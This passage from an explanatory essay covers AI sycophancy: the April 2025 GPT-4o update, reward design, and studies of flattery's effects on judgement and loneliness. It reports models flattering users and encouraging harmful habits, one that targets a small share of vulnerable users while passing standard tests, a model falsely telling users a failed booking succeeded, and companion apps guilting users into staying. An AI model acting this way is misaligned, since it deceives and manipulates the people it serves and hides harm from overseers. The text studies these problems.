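Here *p* is the average of the two rates and *d* is the difference between them. A program could hold 6,600 conversations fairly cheaply. Showing why the rate changed is harder, because an ordinary update can also change which products a model tends to choose, as it did with Gemini in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop. An assistant with long-term memory might also treat real users differently from the testers' invented ones.

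All of these proposals assume that an agent should be loyal to its user. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, question this in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*. They describe a relationship between the assistant, the user, the developer and society, and call an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of these four at another's expense. A shopping assistant that secretly takes a commission favours its developer over its user. One that writes a hundred fake reviews at its user's request favours the user over everyone else.

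Gabriel and colleagues' definition covers a case that pure loyalty handles badly, the campus where each student's agent correctly advises keeping TikTok although many of the students would pay to be rid of it. An assistant that also considered the other students might help them leave together. But the definition depends on the word "disproportionately" and doesn't specify how much weight each party's interests should get. A company that wanted to put its own interests first could call almost any compromise proportionate, and a user would find it harder to prove that the balance was wrong than to prove that a butler had taken a bribe.

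## Are AI assistants repeating the failures of recommenders?

Even when nobody pays for an assistant to favor their interests, it can fail its users by flattering or agreeing with them at the expense of truth or their own interests. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. The best-documented case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within a week of releasing it.

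### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the episode, mentions that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

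OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explains that the company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to memory and fresher data.

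Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from users had probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not say how much of the shift came from this data, so the episode is only fairly good evidence against using it as a reward.

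OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small number of people who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. It released the update because of the positive results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a weak check on this update because it partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the update had trained the model to improve. A model that had learned to flatter people would probably do well on such a test. YouTube's tests had the same weakness when they used watch time as one measure of a recommender trained on watch time.

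OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The added weight should help if people come to regret flattery, but it won't help much if they keep coming back for it.

### From clicks to thumbs

Suppose a man asks ChatGPT whether he should give up his job to sell candles. One possible answer is candid about the risks, and another calls the plan inspired. The main reward signal prefers the candid answer, but people are more likely to give the flattering one a thumbs-up. The total score depends on how much the thumbs count:

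| Answer | Main signal | Chance of a thumbs-up | Total if thumbs count for 20% | Total if thumbs count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The flattering answer scores higher once the thumbs ratings carry more than about 43% of the weight. Training then makes similar answers more likely on other topics as well as candles. Nobody at the company has to want a flattering model for this to happen, just as nobody at Facebook had to want angry comments.

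A thumbs-up is better evidence than a click in one respect, because people click a link before seeing what is behind it but rate an answer after reading it. Like the scores in the music recommender Ringo, a thumbs-up is an explicit rating. But enjoyment is most of what matters in music, whereas the man with the candles rates the advice before he has tried following it.

A recommender also has to choose from what people have already made, so it can flatter someone only if a suitable article or video exists. A language model writes a new answer each time, and training can shape every sentence to win approval.

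Two studies from 2026 suggest that approval is only part of the explanation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed three small open models through training. Developers first train a model to predict text, then show it examples of good answers, and finally train it on which of two answers is preferred. After the second stage, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after the third. The third stage, preference training, raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

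In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked at the human judgements themselves. Paid workers comparing answers preferred the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. For votes by users of a public website, the figures were 28.4% and 19.8%. In a third set, from five countries, there was almost no difference. People also often preferred agreement when the user was right, which is not a fault.

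Some cases were worse than the average, however. When a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the website's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points. These voters are the people most like ChatGPT's users, since they were judging answers for themselves.

Neither study tested thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a product with hundreds of millions of users. GPT-4o also became noticeably more sycophantic from one update to the next, so its earliest training cannot fully explain its sycophancy. Still, the two studies make it unlikely that removing the ratings would eliminate sycophancy, because a model can also learn it from the examples its developers choose.

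### A model that picks its targets

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model learns mainly from approval. The researchers started with a small Meta model that had already had safety training. It talked to simulated users, played by other language models, who rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained it to write more like its best-rated conversations and less like its worst-rated ones.

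In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a problem such as drinking or gambling and rewarded it for supporting what they wanted to do. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage them. In another, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and could not see the tool, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

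Not all real people would reward a therapist for encouraging them to drink, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapist's users "gameable", meaning that they would approve of harmful advice. The model could read a few notes about each user's background and character. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, it learned to recognise them from the notes and encouraged their bad habits, while giving the other 98% suitable advice.

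Misbehavior toward a small share of users is hard to catch. If a model misbehaves with 2% of people, a tester who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). An A/B test could even make the harm look like an improvement, because if the thumbs-up rate among the gameable users rose from 40% to 90%, the overall rate would rise by one percentage point. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not distinguish the model trained with 2% gameable users from the original.

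The researchers tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety data to each round of training did little, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often worked better. In the booking test, though, this filtering stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant learned to talk people out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

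The experiment resembles Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, in which a recommender first worked out a user's politics and then exploited them. That recommender had to plan over many articles, but Williams and colleagues' conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. A model can therefore learn this kind of exploitation without long-term goals if users' immediate approval is a bad guide to their interests.

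The researchers set how the simulated users would behave, so the results show that a model can learn to target people, not that any assistant on the market does. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one signal among several, which is a milder form of the same training. Still, the main condition for such targeting is that some users reward bad advice, and among hundreds of millions of real users, some surely will.

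### What flattery does to judgement

The largest study of how sycophantic advice affects people is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). It first found that 11 models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than human advisers did. It also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts whose writers other members had judged to be wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

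They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Some talked to a version that was about as sycophantic as commercial models, and the rest talked to a non-sycophantic one. Afterwards, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the others did. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

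Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), they rated its answers 9% higher in quality. A company that chose between the two chatbots by ratings or return visits would therefore pick the one that left people less willing to apologise, which is much the same problem as with the potato chips.

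The experiment measured people's stated intentions right after one conversation, but didn't track whether they later apologised. It also compared a flattering chatbot with a candid one, so it can't show whether people would have been better off without any chatbot.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include people who got no advice. Its 1,500 participants made decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market or sharing with a stranger. Each person first said which way they were leaning. Those who got advice then talked to either an ordinary AI model or one told to be more sycophantic.

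The ordinary model was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported what the person already leaned towards. Yet people who talked to it ended up further from their first leanings than people who got no advice. The gap between those who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, and answers to questions with a correct solution became slightly more accurate. Apparently the advice contained enough new information to outweigh the sycophancy. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann had asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the opposite.

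With the more sycophantic model, however, most of the benefit disappeared, and people's choices were about as far apart as they were without any advice.

The two studies can both be right, because flattering advice can be worse than candid advice and still better than none. This is particularly true of investments, where most people have something to learn. When a user asks about a quarrel with a friend, the model gets only the user's account, so it has less information to offer and more room to favor the user.

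The two studies' findings seem to differ more on what people want. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot, while Conlon and Schwardmann's found the more sycophantic one less useful and less enjoyable. People may like some flattery and dislike a lot of it. If so, competition should stop companies from making assistants ever more sycophantic, but it would not make the assistants fully candid. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their participants' standard opening messages to 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy in newer ones.

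### Loneliness and long goodbyes

Three decades after her first agents, Maes returned to the subject as a co-author of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

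People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier at the end of the study, even after the researchers adjusted for initial loneliness. They also saw less of other people, depended more on the chatbot emotionally, and showed more signs of compulsive use. But the researchers had randomly assigned the voices and topics, not the amount of use. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and used ChatGPT more as a result.

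Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it cannot show how people would have fared over the same four weeks without one. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less, and Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both. The voices seemed to help, since people who used them were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed for the same length of time, but this advantage faded among heavy users. Comparing people with equal use is also a little misleading, because the expressive voice led people to talk for longer, about six minutes a day compared with four for text.

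A survey that asks about AI companions and loneliness at the same time has a similar problem, because it can't show which came first. Lonely teenagers may turn to AI for company, AI may keep some teenagers from making friends, or something else, such as moving to a new town, may lead to both loneliness and AI use.

There is better evidence that some companion apps pressure people to keep talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model chat with six popular apps 200 times each, say goodbye after four exchanges, and record the reply. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used guilt, curiosity or other emotional pressure to delay the user. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes well-being, never did.

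One experiment tested whether such replies keep people chatting. In it, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received one of six replies. After a polite farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds. When it said it existed only for them and begged them not to leave, they stayed for 42 seconds.

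People stayed out of curiosity, anger or politeness rather than enjoyment. The hint of a secret made them curious, and the more controlling replies made some of them angry enough to argue. Three-quarters of those who wrote back after a manipulative reply said again that they wanted to leave. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, their reflective side had already decided to go, but the extra messages would still have counted as engagement.

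In a final experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would abandon the app, so the tactics may not be profitable in the long run. The study also doesn't show that anyone designed them. A chatbot that plays a romantic character might plead with a departing user because characters in fiction do. But a company that tracks only session length would have no reason to stop it.

### Sycophancy in 2026

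Companies have had time to respond to the GPT-4o episode, and some current models are much less sycophantic than others. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, tested 18 models on 349 claims, such as whether social media makes teenagers anxious. They wrote up to 32 messages about each claim, some by a user who seemed to believe it and some by a user who seemed to doubt it, and measured how far the model's answer moved with the user's apparent belief:

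log-odds of the model's belief = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the user's belief

The score is *b* × 100, averaged over the claims. A score of zero means the user's opinion makes no difference. Suppose a model gives a claim a 50% chance when the user is neutral. With a score of 28, it would express about 40% confidence to a user who thinks the claim 20% likely, and about 60% to a user who thinks it 80% likely. With a score of 70, it would express about 27% and 73%.

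Botas and colleagues tested ordinary conversation separately from instructions, in which the user assigns a task that takes the claim for granted. These were some of the scores in August 2026:

| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

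A score of 1 shows that a company can train a capable model that hardly defers to its users in conversation. But all 18 models deferred more when they were given a task. Some deference is fine on tasks, since a person who wants talking points for a debate does not need to hear that the other side has a case. The researchers tried to keep only requests where the truth mattered.

These scores cover single messages in English about factual claims, so a model could do well and still flatter someone about a quarrel or a poem. Measurements of sycophancy are also sensitive to method. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research in which phrasing the user's message as a question instead of an assertion changed the results substantially. It also cites a concern that researchers often rely on automated judges without comparing them with people. Botas and colleagues made that comparison, and their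 judges agreed fairly well with human readers. Changing the judges altered the size of the scores but hardly affected the ranking.

Personalisation can make sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before the user's message. This raised by about 7 percentage points the rate at which the models agreed when they should have objected. A long text on an unrelated subject did not have this effect. OpenAI had noticed in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

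This finding complicates the case for personal agents. Maes wanted agents to know their users' interests and habits so that they could serve them better. An assistant that knows someone is a vegetarian can suggest better restaurants, but it can also use the same profile to infer what that person would like to hear.

### How an assistant differs from a feed

Users can tell an assistant what they want in words, such as blunt criticism of a business plan, which they could not express by clicking on videos. Some evidence suggests that written instructions affect sycophancy. OpenAI reduced much of the harm on that Sunday night by changing the system prompt, and Conlon and Schwardmann made a model more sycophantic with a prompt. It is less clear that users will write such instructions themselves. Many people have never heard of YouTube's "Not interested" button, and a person who is enjoying praise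 has little reason to ask for less of it.

Assistant makers also publish how they want their models to behave. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025. That didn't prevent the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but it gave people a standard to judge it by, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Facebook took three years to stop promoting civic posts based on predicted comments. The comparison slightly favors OpenAI, because a chatbot's excessive praise is easier to notice than a ranking formula's treatment of angry posts, which users can't see from a single feed.

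The third difference, that many users pay, has the least evidence behind it. None of these experiments compared paying users with non-paying ones. The companion apps are weak evidence that payment is not enough. Replika and Character.ai sold premium features and showed no advertisements at the time, yet they pressured departing users more often than Chai, which sold premium features and showed advertisements. Six apps are too few to settle the matter, and subscriptions to companion apps may depend on attachment in a way that subscriptions to coding assistants do not.

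Other differences, including the privacy of the conversation, make an assistant more dangerous than a feed. Other readers of a misleading Facebook post may object in the comments. The people who asked Reddit whether they were in the wrong heard from strangers who said yes. If they had asked an assistant instead, they might have heard from nobody else. In the earlier version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. Privacy also makes harm harder for outsiders to find, as Williams and colleagues' finding about 2% of users suggests, although that evidence comes from a simulation.

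People may also trust an assistant more than a feed, since many ask chatbots for an impartial opinion and few open TikTok for one. No experiment here compared the two directly, but Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic advice had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Telling people that the advice came from an AI did not weaken the effect.

Finally, an assistant can act on a user's behalf. Kay expected people to delegate most readily where mistakes are easy to undo, but someone falsely told that a flight is booked may find out only at the airport. There is good evidence that sycophancy extends to tasks, since every model Botas and colleagues tested deferred more to instructions. In one of their examples, a doctor wrongly believes a patient is out of danger and asks for a report to support sending the patient home. An assistant can correct a user's error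 without refusing the task. When they asked for a sign that contained an exaggerated health claim, Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign and corrected the number, while Grok 4.6 repeated the exaggeration.
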